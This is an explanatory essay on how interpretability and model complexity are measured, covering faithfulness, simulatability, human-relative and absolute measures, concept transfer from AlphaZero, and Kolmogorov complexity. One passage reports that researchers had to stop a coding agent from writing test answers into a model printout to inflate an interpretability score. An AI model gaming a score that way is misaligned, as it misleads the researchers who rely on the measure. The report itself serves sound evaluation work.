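# Human-relative and absolute measures of interpretability and model complexity

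## What is being measured, with four small examples

Interpretability is the degree to which someone can understand how a machine-learning model gets from its inputs to its outputs. The field has never agreed on a tighter definition. Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2019), in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, trace the complaint that the concept is ill-defined back to 1994, and *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) repeats it. People who build, buy or regulate models still want to measure it. Some measure how well people cope with a model, while others measure the model itself, usually by the length of its shortest complete description. The same model can do well on one kind of measure and badly on the other.

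### Models, explanations and readers

A model is a function from inputs to outputs, together with the form it is written in, such as network weights, a decision tree, a set of rules or a program. Some definitions leave out the form. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler, 2026) defines a model as any fixed function that produces a prediction from a measurement, so Newton's law of gravity and a neural network are the same kind of thing at different sizes. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) also considers the function without its implementation.

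Interpretability also depends on the form in which a model is written. Take a model with 20 inputs, each on or off, whose output is 1 if input 3 is on, or if input 1 is on and input 2 is off, and otherwise 0. That sentence is one form of the model. Another is a decision tree, a branching chart of yes/no questions, which needs three questions. A third is a printed list of the output for every combination of inputs, which has 1,048,576 (2^20) lines. All three forms represent the same function, but nobody would find them equally readable.

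An explanation is a description of a model, or a simpler model, meant to help a reader understand the original. The reader is usually a person but can be a program. For the 20-input model, "the output copies input 3" is an explanation. It is slightly wrong because it fails when input 1 is on and inputs 2 and 3 are off, which is one of the eight combinations of those three inputs.

Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what the model does. The easiest way to score it is to count how often their outputs agree, which gives "the output copies input 3" a score of 87.5%. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, note that the literature calls this kind of score fidelity. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, separate behavioural faithfulness, where explanation and model give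 the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where the steps of the explanation also match the steps inside the model. Suppose a computer stores the 20-input model as the full printed list. The one-sentence rule then agrees with it on every line but misdescribes the mechanism, which is a look-up. Here the error is harmless, because anyone can check all the lines. Real models have far too many possible inputs to check, so a correct account of the mechanism is some of the best evidence about what they do on untested inputs.

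Jacovi and Goldberg want researchers to distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation. In their example, a judge reads a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an account of how the program reached it. A convincing but false account may leave the judge worse off than no account. Herman (2017), in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, saw the same danger in research practice. People trust explanations that fit what they already believe, so a score based on their approval can reward explanations that agree with a mistaken reader. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, still ask for causal tests to tell plausible explanations from faithful ones. In these tests, a researcher changes something inside the network and watches the output.

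Jacovi and Goldberg also argue for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, because an explanation approximates the model, loses information, and so must be wrong somewhere. This is true of approximations but not of every short explanation, since the one-sentence rule is much shorter than the printed list and still gives every output.

Simulatability is how well a reader can predict a model's outputs from its written form or from an explanation. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, described it as a person's ability to take the input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation in reasonable time. Lipton conceded that "reasonable" is subjective, but thought the limits of human cognition would keep the disagreement within several orders of magnitude. *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018) sets a threshold at which a decision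 tree counts as simulatable if it has at most two levels of questions and four end points. The 20-input model narrowly fails because its smallest tree has four end points but three levels.

Simulatability can also be tested directly. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) describes a forward-simulation test, in which a person sees an explanation and an input and predicts the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. Such studies are hard to run on a large scale, as *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) notes, and researchers now often have a language model make the predictions instead. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses both people and language models.

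Raw scores on these tests overstate how much the explanation helps. The 20-input model outputs 1 for 62.5% of input combinations, so a reader who ignores the explanation and always answers 1 scores 62.5%. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) corrects for this by measuring the improvement over a predictor that has not seen the explanation.

### Why anyone wants a number

Many systems do not need to be interpretable. Doshi-Velez and Kim give the example of sorting post by postal code, a well-studied problem that machines have proved able to handle. They argue that interpretability is needed when designers cannot specify everything they want from a system, either because they cannot list every way it might fail or because they cannot turn an idea such as fairness into a formula. Lipton retells a medical case in which a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia gave asthma patients a lower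 risk. This matched the data, because hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively. If hospitals had used the model to decide whom to treat first, asthma patients would have lost that care. The model's accuracy on past records would not have revealed the problem, but a doctor who could read the model might have noticed it.

Comparing models requires measurement, though noticing one bad rule does not. Within one type of model, researchers count parts, such as nonzero coefficients in a linear model or nodes in a tree. *Symbolic Quantile Regression for the Interpretable Prediction of Conditional Quantiles* (2025) points out that such counts can't be compared across types, and favours a measure called decision complexity, the smallest number of parameters that a classifier needs to make one prediction. In *Agentic-imodels*, Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026) avoid the problem by printing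 a fitted model as text, asking a language model questions about its behaviour, and using the share of correct answers as the score. Ordinary linear regression scored 0.69, while TabPFN, the most accurate of the standard methods they tried, scored 0.17.

A number is also necessary to set a requirement. The European data-protection regulation does not give one. *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (Slack, Friedler and colleagues, 2019) recounts that commentators first read the regulation as granting a right to an explanation, and later a narrower right to "meaningful information". Neither phrase gives an engineer a limit to meet. Rao defines such a limit mathematically, by counting a function as interpretable if its complexity is at most some number k. The definition does not supply the value of k, which represents the mental capacity a person has available.

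The most demanding use is training. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code while forcing most of their weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. For each of 20 simple tasks, they then removed every part of the network not needed for the task and counted the remaining connections. These circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary network of comparable quality. Gao and colleagues call circuit size "only a proxy for interpretability", and they spent about a researcher-day on each of three circuits to check that a person could understand it.

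That caution matters more when a score is used to train models than when it is used to compare them, because an optimiser will exploit any gap between the score and the understanding it is meant to measure. Singh and colleagues had a coding agent redesign models to raise their interpretability score. They had to instruct the agent not to write the answers to the test questions into the printout, and they held back 157 of their 200 tests as a check.

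### Two families of measure

A human-relative measure depends on what people can hold in mind, learn or predict. Doshi-Velez and Kim, for example, call a system interpretable if its workings can be put "to a human" in terms that the person understands. Fürnkranz and colleagues call one model more comprehensible than another if a user makes fewer mistakes when applying it to new cases. An implausible model can still score well on this measure. Their example is a forecast that the temperature rises on odd-numbered days and falls on even-numbered ones, which anyone can apply.

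An absolute measure is defined on the model alone, without reference to a reader. The usual starting point is description length, the number of bits (yes/no choices) needed to write something down in a stated language or code. The language must be stated because the same function can have a short description in one language and a very long one in another. Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes the function, is the standard attempt to remove this dependence on language.

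These measures can disagree even when no people are involved. *Evaluating Explanations*, a companion paper by Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), distinguishes the number of things an explanation mentions, its description length, and its Kolmogorov complexity. Ayonrinde and Jaburi warn that different forms of simplicity may rank explanations differently, and they consider how to choose a suitable one for interpretability an open problem.

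The larger disagreement between the two families is over whether, and how far, a shorter description is easier to understand. Rao equates Kolmogorov complexity with the minimal cognitive resources needed to understand a function's behaviour. Gambhir and colleagues make a weaker claim, treating interpretability as a user's ability to compute, approximate or describe a model and calling it analogous to description length. But Ayonrinde and Jaburi observe that a zip file is not obviously easier to understand than the original, although it is shorter and contains the same information. Rao's equivalence is an assumption about people, so no theorem about program length can establish it.

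### Four functions to rank

Four functions, each with 20 on/off inputs and one output, are enough to make the difficulty concrete.

1. **The rule.** Output 1 if input 3 is on, or if input 1 is on and input 2 is off.
2. **Parity.** Output 1 if an odd number of inputs are on.
3. **The coin-flip table.** Somebody flips a coin for each of the 1,048,576 combinations of inputs and writes down the results.
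4. **The cipher table.** This table is the same size, but a computer fills it in. For each combination it runs a standard cipher, a procedure for scrambling data, under a fixed 128-bit key, and keeps the first bit of the result.

You could rank the four examples from simplest to most complex before reading on. Your ranking will depend on what you take "simple" to mean, and the figures below show three possible meanings.

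| Function | Length of a full statement | Work for one output | Chance that switching one random input changes the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | 65 characters | read 1 to 3 inputs | 1 in 16 |
| Parity | 42 characters | read all 20 inputs, tracking odd or even | certain |
| Coin-flip table | 1,048,576 bits | read all 20 inputs, find the line | about 1 in 2 |
| Cipher table | a 128-bit key and the cipher's program | read all 20 inputs, then run the cipher | about 1 in 2 |

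If simple means easy to state, then in English parity is the simplest, the rule is a close second, the cipher table is third and the coin-flip table is a distant last. Coin flips almost never contain a pattern that allows a description shorter than the table itself. The cipher table looks just as patternless, but a key and a short program can reproduce all of it. The order depends on the language, and it changes if the functions are written as decision trees. The rule then needs only three questions. Parity needs 1,048,575, the maximum for any function of 20 inputs, because every branch must include a question about each input.

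If simple means easy to carry out, the rule is the simplest of the four. A reader can stop after looking at input 3 half the time, and needs 1.75 inputs on average. Parity and the coin-flip table come next and are about equally easy. Parity takes 20 small steps with almost nothing to remember, while the table, at 5,000 outputs per page, fills a book of some 210 pages in which the reader has to find one entry. The table is huge but quick to use, and Lipton allowed for cases like this by suggesting two kinds of simulatability, one based on the total size of a model and one on the work per prediction. The cipher table is far easier to state than the coin-flip table but the hardest of the four to carry out, since working a modern cipher with pencil and paper takes a thousand or more small operations for a single output. Printing the finished table would reduce that work to a look-up without changing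 the function.

Being easy to anticipate is a separate property. Slack and colleagues distinguish running a model on a given input from saying what happens when the input changes a little, and they illustrate both with a defence lawyer whose client has received a risk score from a computer. The lawyer may want to check that the score is right, and may also want to argue about how much it would change if some detail of the client's record were different. Parity is the easiest of the four examples to anticipate. Switching any input always changes the output, so anyone who knows the old answer also knows the new one. For the rule, guessing "no change" without looking is correct 15 times in 16, because 17 of the inputs never matter. For both tables, the reader has no better method than starting again.

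Anticipating can also mean predicting the output when part of the input is missing, and by that measure parity ranks last instead of first. Suppose one of the 20 inputs, chosen at random, is illegible. A careful reader using the rule will still be right about 97% of the time. With the coin-flip table, the reader can look up the two lines that match the legible inputs. Their outputs agree about half the time, so the reader is right about 75% of the time on average. With parity, the two possible outputs always differ, so the other 19 inputs don't help the reader guess.

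## Deciding whose understanding counts

The rankings of the four functions assumed a careful, patient adult with pencil and paper. Another reader would rank them differently. Someone with a laptop, the key and the cipher's program can produce any line of the cipher table in a fraction of a second, while a child who has not learned the word "odd" cannot use the short statement of parity. Researchers disagree over whether the definition of interpretability should depend on the reader. Some define it for people, some for a reader specified in the definition, and some without reference to any reader. In *Philosophy of science at sea*, a review of the philosophical literature, Beisbart and Räz (2022) hold that such questions depend on what explanation and understanding are, which philosophers of science have debated since at least the 1940s.

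### Interpretable to people

Doshi-Velez and Kim include the words "to a human" in their definition of interpretability, and Lipton's account of simulatability depends on the limits of human cognition. The main argument for defining interpretability relative to humans is that people want interpretable models because they have decisions to make. An explanation that only a machine can follow doesn't help a doctor or a rejected loan applicant.

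Broniatowski (2021), in *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), starts from laws that require companies to give reasons. Under American credit rules, for example, a lender who rejects an application must disclose the principal reasons and accurately describe the factors it considered. Broniatowski distinguishes explanation from interpretation. An explanation describes the mechanism that produced an output, and mostly suits engineers who have to fix the system. An interpretation is what the output means for someone's decision, given their goals and background knowledge. If a car's engine light comes on, the explanation might be that the software detected irregular fuel flow, while the interpretation for the driver is that the car needs to go to a mechanic.

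The distinction comes from experimental psychology. In the theory Broniatowski uses, people store both a precise version of what they read and a simple gist, and they use the gist to make decisions. A beachgoer who reads that the chance of rain is 6.1342% takes this to mean "essentially no chance" and goes to the beach. A meteorologist who can read the forecasting model's coefficients may recognise an approaching cold front and make other plans. How much meaning people can draw from technical detail depends on their skill and personality. Broniatowski therefore wants designers to ask for whom a system is interpretable and to tailor its output to different types of user.

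The report is research, not a binding standard, but it gives "interpretable" an official sense that differs from the one most measures are based on. The driver has all the interpretation they need, yet would fail any simulatability test because they could not predict when the light will next come on.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue more generally that the best explanation of a model depends on who is reading it. Readers have different concepts and expectations, so they find different explanations easy to understand. They also have different aims. A rough explanation can be enough to monitor or steer a model, but guaranteeing its behaviour requires a precise one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote the researcher Dmitry Vaintrob: "There is only interpreting a neural network at a given scale of precision." They add that someone must also choose how to measure precision. In the 20-input example, the explanation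 "the output copies input 3" is good enough for a reader who wants to switch the output on, but useless to one who must rule out every error.

Automatic methods also depend on judgments about what people can understand. A sparse autoencoder, for example, rewrites a network's internal activity as a combination of simpler features. Its users assume that only a few features are active at a time and that the features combine by addition. Researchers choose such assumptions partly because they expect people to find the results easier to follow.

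Ayonrinde and Jaburi, however, think that whether an explanation is faithful does not depend on the reader. In their view, a trained network contains a single idealised account of its own workings, the "ur-explanation", and an explanation is faithful to the extent that it matches this account. The reader's needs are one factor in deciding which faithful explanation is best.

An objection to all human-relative definitions is that a model's interpretability score can change while the model stays the same. If every defence lawyer took a course in statistics, the risk-score model used in their cases would become more interpretable. Supporters of these definitions can answer that many useful properties also depend on people. A Dutch manual is readable to people who know Dutch, and its publisher can test how readable it is. But the publisher has to test it on people who know Dutch, and a definition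 of interpretability that refers only to "a human" doesn't specify whom to test.

### Interpretable to a named reader

If a definition of interpretability must specify a reader, that reader need not be human. Writing about computer simulations in 2009, the philosopher Paul Humphreys called a process epistemically opaque to an agent at a given time if the agent does not know all of the process's epistemically relevant elements. These are roughly the steps that bear on whether its results should be believed. The process is essentially opaque if the agent's nature makes that knowledge impossible. This distinguishes a reader who has not yet studied a model from one who could never understand it.

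Pan and Zhang (2021), in *The Definitions of Interpretability and Learning of Interpretable Models*, define the idea mathematically for a reader A and a model B, both of which turn inputs into outputs. Given a small tolerance δ, B is δ-interpretable by A on an input x if A can process x and the two outputs differ by less than δ. Where the intermediate steps are visible, each intermediate result of B must also lie within δ of a result that A reaches on the way to its own output. A may have extra steps that B lacks, so B can be interpretable by A without A being interpretable by B. The degree of interpretability, u, is the share of B's inputs on which the condition holds.

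Under the output-only version, agreement is the same as understanding. A reader who believes that the 20-input rule copies input 3 gives the same answer as the rule on 87.5% of inputs, so the rule is interpretable to this reader to degree 0.875, even though their theory of it is wrong. The step-by-step version is harder to satisfy by luck, but a copy of a network agrees with the original at every step, so every network is perfectly interpretable to its copy.

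In *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning*, Scorzato raises the same objection to an earlier definition, which calls a method interpretable if a user can correctly and efficiently predict its results. A user who is allowed tools can run an identical network, so every method counts as interpretable. If the definition forbids tools, most of modern science fails the test because it relies on computers. Naming the reader reduces the problem, because "interpretable to its own copy" is clearly different from "interpretable to a doctor". But a high score is useful only if the reader resembles the person who will use the model. Language models that stand in for people in simulatability tests must meet the same condition.

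Pan and Zhang wanted to use human readers but could not describe one mathematically. People may recognise a handwritten 4 as an angled stroke crossed by a vertical one, as a vertical stroke and a plus sign, or without noticing any parts. There may be infinitely many ways to recognise it, and nobody has a formula for them. Pan and Zhang therefore gave up comparing a network with a mathematical model of a human. Instead, they trained the network one layer at a time, showed a user what each unit responded to, and kept the units that the user recognised as a meaningful concept. This procedure relies on one person's judgement, although their definition does not favour any particular reader.

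### Interpretable to nobody in particular

Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, reject the common claim that a model becomes less explainable as it becomes more complex. They argue that none of four philosophical accounts of explanation sets a limit on complexity. On the oldest account, to explain an event is to deduce it from laws and particular facts. For example, a magnet near a steel ball explains why the ball moves, given the law that magnets attract iron-bearing metals. Adding the friction of the table, the starting distance and the detailed equations for the force would make this harder to follow, but it would still be a deduction, and so an explanation.

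They apply this to a hospital system that sorts mammograms into four categories of breast density. It uses an 18-layer network, which researchers trained and tested on 58,894 mammograms from 39,272 women. In clinical use, its choice among the four categories agreed with expert assessment 90% of the time. To explain why it put an image in a particular category, a person can list the numbers that encode the image, all the network's weights and connections, and the rule that the most probable category wins. The classification follows from these by arithmetic. A standard network of this design has about 11 million weights, so listing them at 500 to a page would take more than 20,000 pages.

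Critics reply that something nobody can understand should not be called an explanation. Philosophers who hold pragmatic accounts treat understanding as part of what makes an explanation good or successful. Erasmus and colleagues answer that people can explain things they do not understand, as students often do, and that most current theories treat an explanation as necessary but not sufficient for understanding. This answer is persuasive as far as it goes, since a correct proof is still a proof when a student cannot follow it.

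It also makes explainability useless as a measure. In this sense, the coin-flip table explains its own output, which is 1 because that line of the table has a 1 on it. The weights of every trained network explain its output in the same way, so explainability cannot rank one model above another. Similarly, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) point out in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that researchers have mapped the entire nervous system of the worm *C. elegans* and still lack a meaningful understanding of how it works.

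Erasmus and colleagues keep the reader in their account of interpretability. They define interpretation as something a person does to one explanation to produce another that is more understandable. They also draw on philosophers who agree that understanding depends on more than the explanation itself, most of whom think it involves the audience. In their view, whether someone grasps an explanation depends on the reader, but the explanation exists regardless. Someone who thinks interpretability must be relative to people could accept all of this.

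Scorzato goes further and defines interpretability, too, without reference to a reader. Scorzato starts from the definition "the degree to which a human can understand the cause of a decision" and identifies the causes of a model's predictions with its assumptions, meaning everything needed to reproduce those predictions. The calculation that leads from assumptions to predictions does not count, because many of the best scientific theories consist of a few equations whose consequences take a computer millions of operations to work out, and nobody calls the theories uninterpretable for that reason. Under this definition, the shorter a model's assumptions are, the more interpretable it is. Neural networks do badly because nobody knows which details of their training affect the outcome, so their stated assumptions have to include all of them.

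By this standard the cipher table is very interpretable because its program and key are short, even though it is the hardest of the four functions to carry out by hand. Scorzato would accept that result, since the measure is meant for judging reliability, not ease of calculation. A reviewer who can list all of a model's assumptions at least knows which assumptions to evaluate.

Anyone can make a model's statement short by inventing a suitable vocabulary. Suppose a network sorts pictures into cats and dogs, and let ξ be its final score, running from 0 for cat to 1 for dog. In terms of ξ, the network reduces to "cat if ξ is below one half". Scorzato prevents such shortcuts by requiring the model's assumptions to connect to quantities that people can measure. On Scorzato's account, a measurable quantity cannot take different values, each with high confidence, for things that look the same. ξ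 fails this test because adversarial examples, which are pictures altered too slightly for anyone to notice, can move it from almost certainly cat to almost certainly dog.

But in this example the things have to look the same to a person, because Scorzato sets the limit of precision by human sensitivity. Scorzato is right that the measure does not depend on individual skill, but it does depend on human eyesight. A designer could use a camera's precision instead, which would make the measure relative to the camera. Sarkar (2022), in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?*, makes a related complaint about every mathematically defined explanation. The explanation's content is the same for all observers, but only in the weak sense that a person's words are the same whoever hears them. People still have to choose the definition and interpret the result.

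Distinguishing "an explanation exists" from "someone grasps it" therefore resolves much of the dispute. Erasmus and colleagues are right that complex models still have explanations, and Doshi-Velez and Kim are right that most people who ask for interpretability want to grasp something. The remaining disagreement is partly about what a word means, which matters when the word is in a contract or a law. A supplier that promised an "explainable" model could deliver 20,000 pages of weights and meet Erasmus and colleagues' definition. The rest is the factual question of whether a shorter statement makes a model easier to grasp. It does not for the cipher table, at least if grasping a model means being able to say what it will do.

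### Whether human limits are fixed

A reader's abilities can change, so better teaching may make a model understandable even if nobody understands it today. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare two sets, the concepts a machine uses and the concepts people understand. Some machine concepts lie outside the human set but could enter it with effort, translation or a good explanation. Others, which they call alien concepts, might be impossible to translate into human terms. If a model's behaviour depends heavily on alien concepts, better explanations will not make it understandable.

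Their Principle of Explanatory Optimism is the conjecture that this does not happen. The strong form says that people can understand everything important to the behaviour of an intelligence whose knowledge falls within some "explanatory complexity class". The weak form says the same of most of its important behaviour. Both forms allow people as much time as they need, along with concise explanations, memory devices and other tools. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think that research on the inner workings of networks depends on the weak form, since researchers who could not understand most of what they found would have no way to proceed.

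They offer no argument that either form is true, and they leave the complexity class for others to define. They do offer an analogy from the physicist David Deutsch. Any universal computer can simulate any other, given enough time and memory, and perhaps some minds can likewise understand anything that a comparable mind understands. The analogy is weaker than it looks, because a person can carry out the steps of a computation without understanding them. A person with pencil and paper can, in principle, work through any network, but after a thousand operations on the cipher, that person has one output and no better idea of the next.

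Allowing people "as much time as they need" is also a generous assumption. Sarkar calculates that one person checking the labels of the 14 million pictures in ImageNet, a standard collection for training image classifiers, would need more than 40 years at 30 seconds a picture and eight hours a day. Explanations take less time because they leave things out, but readers can still absorb only a limited amount. Sarkar concludes that as models grow, explanations of a given form have to discard more and more of what the model does. That people could eventually understand a model may therefore be weak evidence that a safety team can understand it before a release date.

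Some researchers expect the problem to resolve itself, because larger models already share more concepts with people than smaller ones did. Hewitt and colleagues argue instead that the gap between human and machine concepts may have narrowed while machines were catching up with people, but is likely to widen as machines surpass them. They cite the program AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move surprised experts and AlphaGo won, but nine years later Hewitt and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet understood the general concept behind it.

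### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Board games are a good place to look for alien concepts, because programs play them far better than people do and there is a clear test of whether somebody has learned something. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could accurately predict many human chess concepts from the activity inside its trained network, which is evidence against the view that machine concepts are alien as a rule.

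A later study, *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025), reports less reassuring results for a different program, a network with 270 million parameters that plays at grandmaster level. The researchers could detect human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but with only 50% to 65% accuracy in the deeper layers, which contribute more to its strength. They call the deeper representations alien. The result does not support that word, at least in Ayonrinde and Jaburi's sense, because failing to find familiar concepts in a layer does not show that people could never learn the concepts that are there.

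Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tested whether people can learn concepts from AlphaZero. They searched its internal activity for patterns that distinguish the lines of play it chooses from those it rejects, and treated each pattern as a candidate concept. They kept only candidates that seemed both new and teachable. Candidates seemed new if they fitted AlphaZero's games better than human games. To test teachability, they trained a weaker version of AlphaZero on example positions and checked whether it then chose better moves in other positions involving the same concept.

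According to Hewitt and colleagues, all four grandmasters who took part had won a world championship title of some kind. Each worked through 36 to 48 puzzles in three phases. They first solved puzzles without help, then studied puzzles together with AlphaZero's choices, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. All four improved between the first phase and the last, by 42, 25, 16 and 6 percentage points, but the training failed to convey at least one concept.

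Each grandmaster solved few puzzles. If the puzzles were spread evenly over the phases, each had 12 to 16 per phase, so a gain of 6 points is one more correct answer and a gain of 42 points is about five. The smallest gain could easily be due to chance, though the largest is hard to attribute to chance alone. Comparing scores before and after also cannot separate learning a concept from getting used to this kind of puzzle.

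Even with a larger sample, the design could not show how common alien concepts are. Before showing any concepts to people, Schut and colleagues discarded those that a weaker program failed to learn, and a truly alien concept would likely be among them. The study supports the narrower claim that some of what AlphaZero has learned lies outside ordinary human play but can be learned by a few of the strongest players alive. The journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), similarly concludes that machine-guided teaching is possible at the highest human level. This does not show whether a club player could learn the same concepts.

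### New words for machine concepts

Hewitt and colleagues propose that people who study AI systems should coin words for machine concepts that people lack and for human concepts that machines lack. Such words would make discussion quicker, as "fork" and "pin" do for chess players. They think a new word also helps prevent people from assuming that a machine's concept matches a human one. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI found a single unit in a network that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it a sentiment neuron. A made-up name would have reminded readers that the unit's version of sentiment probably differs from the human one.

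To test this, Hewitt and colleagues added new words to the vocabulary of Gemma, a language model from Google. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers. The researchers adjusted only the lists for the new words, using pairs of better and worse responses, so the model processes prompts without those words as it did before.

In two of the three experiments, Hewitt and colleagues taught Gemma a new word for a human concept, response length in one and variety in the other. When they asked for responses of 400 to 600 or 600 to 1,000 words, Gemma never met the limits, but it met them much more often when the new word replaced "ensure" in the request. In the variety experiment, Gemma had to guess a hidden number from 1 to 9. It kept answering 5 or 7, so even 100 guesses gave it only about a 20% chance of finding the number, while random guessing reaches 69% after ten. With the new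 word in the prompt, Gemma's guesses varied much more and its chances rose steeply.

The third experiment went from machine to person, the direction that matters for interpretability. Gemma rated its own responses, and Hewitt and colleagues trained a word to capture what it rated highly. They then asked Gemma for 50 responses that were "extremely" good in this sense and 50 that were "extremely not" good. Gemma rated the first group 3.8 out of 5 on average and the second 3.2. When asked for a tiramisu recipe, it wrote an effusive one in the first case and refused in the second.

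A person can learn from this that Gemma rates refusals poorly, but can say so without any new words. Hewitt and colleagues worked out what their word meant by reading examples and describing them in English. They concede that a long description in existing words may be possible for any concept, but argue that new words are more convenient, since someone who had to define "house" every time would find it hard to talk about houseboats.

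When interpretability is measured by the length of an explanation, a convenient vocabulary matters a good deal, because a new word shortens every explanation that uses it. This only helps readers who have already put effort into learning the word. A chess player can understand "Black wins a piece with a fork" from those seven words and a diagram, but anyone else would need a chess lesson first. Hewitt and colleagues did not test whether people learn machine concepts faster when they have a word for them, so how much training a useful vocabulary would take is unknown.

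### Stating the reader

Anyone who reports how interpretable a model is should state who has to understand it, what training they have, which tools and how much time they get, and what task they must do. For the mammogram network, one test could be whether radiologists with no training in machine learning, given an image and a one-page description of the network, can predict within two minutes which of the four categories it will choose. Another could be whether engineers who know this type of network, given the weights, the test images and a week, can find out why it misclassifies images from one scanner. The same network could do well on one test and badly on the other, and both results would be valid.

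Deciding which tools to allow needs the most care, because of Scorzato's point about copies. If the engineers can run the network on any image, asking them to predict its output doesn't test their understanding, but asking them to find the cause of an error still does. If the radiologists can't use a calculator, the test may penalise a model for arithmetic that no one would do by hand at work.

The task matters as much as the reader. The driver with the engine light needs to know what to do next, the rejected applicant needs to know which factors counted against them, and a reviewer judging reliability needs the full list of assumptions. A measure that leaves out the reader still requires a choice of this kind, because the length of a description depends on the language it is written in.

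## Defining complexity without a reader: Kolmogorov complexity

Measuring a model by the length of its description requires choosing a language for the description. Kolmogorov complexity allows any computer program as a description, and a theorem limits how much the choice of programming language can change the result. Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently arrived at the idea in the mid-1960s. According to *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (Bédard, 2025), Solomonoff was interested in induction, Kolmogorov in information and Chaitin in randomness.

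In *Three Approaches to the Quantitative Definition of Information*, published in Russian in 1965, Kolmogorov (1968) proposed measuring the information in a text by the length of the shortest program that prints it. Once the programming language is fixed, this length depends only on the text. The information theory of the time measured a message against all the other messages that might have been sent. That works for telegrams, but Kolmogorov asked what it could mean for *War and Peace*, since nobody knows the set of possible novels or how probable each one is.

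### The shortest program

Let x be a string, meaning any finite sequence of 0s and 1s, and let U be the reference machine, a computer or programming language that can run every possible program. The Kolmogorov complexity of x is

K_U(x) = min { |p| : U(p) = x },

where |p| is the length of the program p in bits, and U(p) = x means that U, given p, prints x and stops. The running time of p doesn't count. No general procedure can calculate K, although any program that prints x gives an upper limit.

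Bédard uses the first ten billion digits of π as an example. Every digit turns up about equally often, so a code based on frequencies needs more than 33 billion bits. A program that adds up a standard series for π and stops after ten billion digits takes a few lines. (Textbooks distinguish a "plain" version of K from a "prefix" version, in which each program must also mark its own end. The difference grows only with the logarithm of the string's length, and it does not affect anything below.)

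The complexity of a function f is the length of the shortest program that prints f(a) when given any input a. A function of 20 on/off inputs can also be written as a string of its 1,048,576 outputs in order. Adding a loop over all the inputs turns a program for the function into a program for the string, and adding an instruction to look up one output turns a program for the string into a program for the function. The complexities of the function and the string therefore differ by no more than the length of a few instructions.

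Rao values this measure because it does not depend on how anyone represents the function. The one-sentence rule and the printed list of its million outputs therefore have the same complexity, although only the rule is readable.

### The function, the weights and the training data

The complexity of a trained neural network can mean the complexity of at least three things: the function it computes, the file that stores its weights, or its training data.

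Many different sets of weights compute the same function. For example, swapping two units within a layer, along with their connections, reorders the stored weights without changing the outputs. A definition of the function's complexity therefore has to consider every network that computes it. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) does this for one family of networks by taking the smallest total weight size that produces the function. For objects with very high Kolmogorov complexity K, this minimum approaches a fixed multiple of K / log₂ K.

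The size of the weight file is an upper limit on the complexity of the weights, and it can be a very loose one. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) discusses AlphaZero, the program whose chess concepts the grandmasters studied. Its network has tens of millions of parameters, which take up hundreds of millions of bits, but the rules of chess fit in a few hundred bytes and the training procedure is short. If the random choices made during training come from a short seed, a short program can reproduce the weights exactly by rerunning the training.

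In general, and ignoring small constants,

K(function) ≤ K(weights) ≤ K(data) + K(training program and random seed).

Training data can be far more complex than the function a network learns from it. Suppose someone trains a network on a million examples of the 20-input rule, choosing the inputs by flipping coins. The list of examples has a complexity of about 20 million bits, because it records 20 coin flips per example. If training succeeds, the network still computes a rule that can be stated in one sentence.

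When a model produces random outputs, as chatbots do, the rule that generates the outputs can be much simpler than the outputs themselves. "Flip a coin a million times" is a very short instruction, but almost any particular result of following it is complex. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, measure the complexity of a model's task by the average complexity of the correct output given the input. They show that the complexity of the rule would be the wrong quantity for their purpose.

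### The invariance theorem

K_U has the reference machine U in its definition, so it might seem no more absolute than a word count in English. The invariance theorem limits the damage. Take a second machine V, and let q be the shortest program that prints x on V. Since U can run any program, there is a translator t, which is a program for U that reads programs written for V and carries them out. Then t followed by q prints x on U, so

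K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + |t|.

The same argument with a translator in the other direction gives K_V(x) ≤ K_U(x) + |t′|. If c is the length of the longer translator, then

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c for every x.

The constant c depends on the two machines but not on x, so it is the same for the parity function as for *War and Peace*. The constant is added, which is a stronger guarantee than the constant factor Rao describes. The proof assumes that U accepts the program q unchanged. Bédard points out that the theorem does not hold for a universal machine that requires its programs in a wasteful code, such as one that writes the number 1,000 as a thousand 1s.

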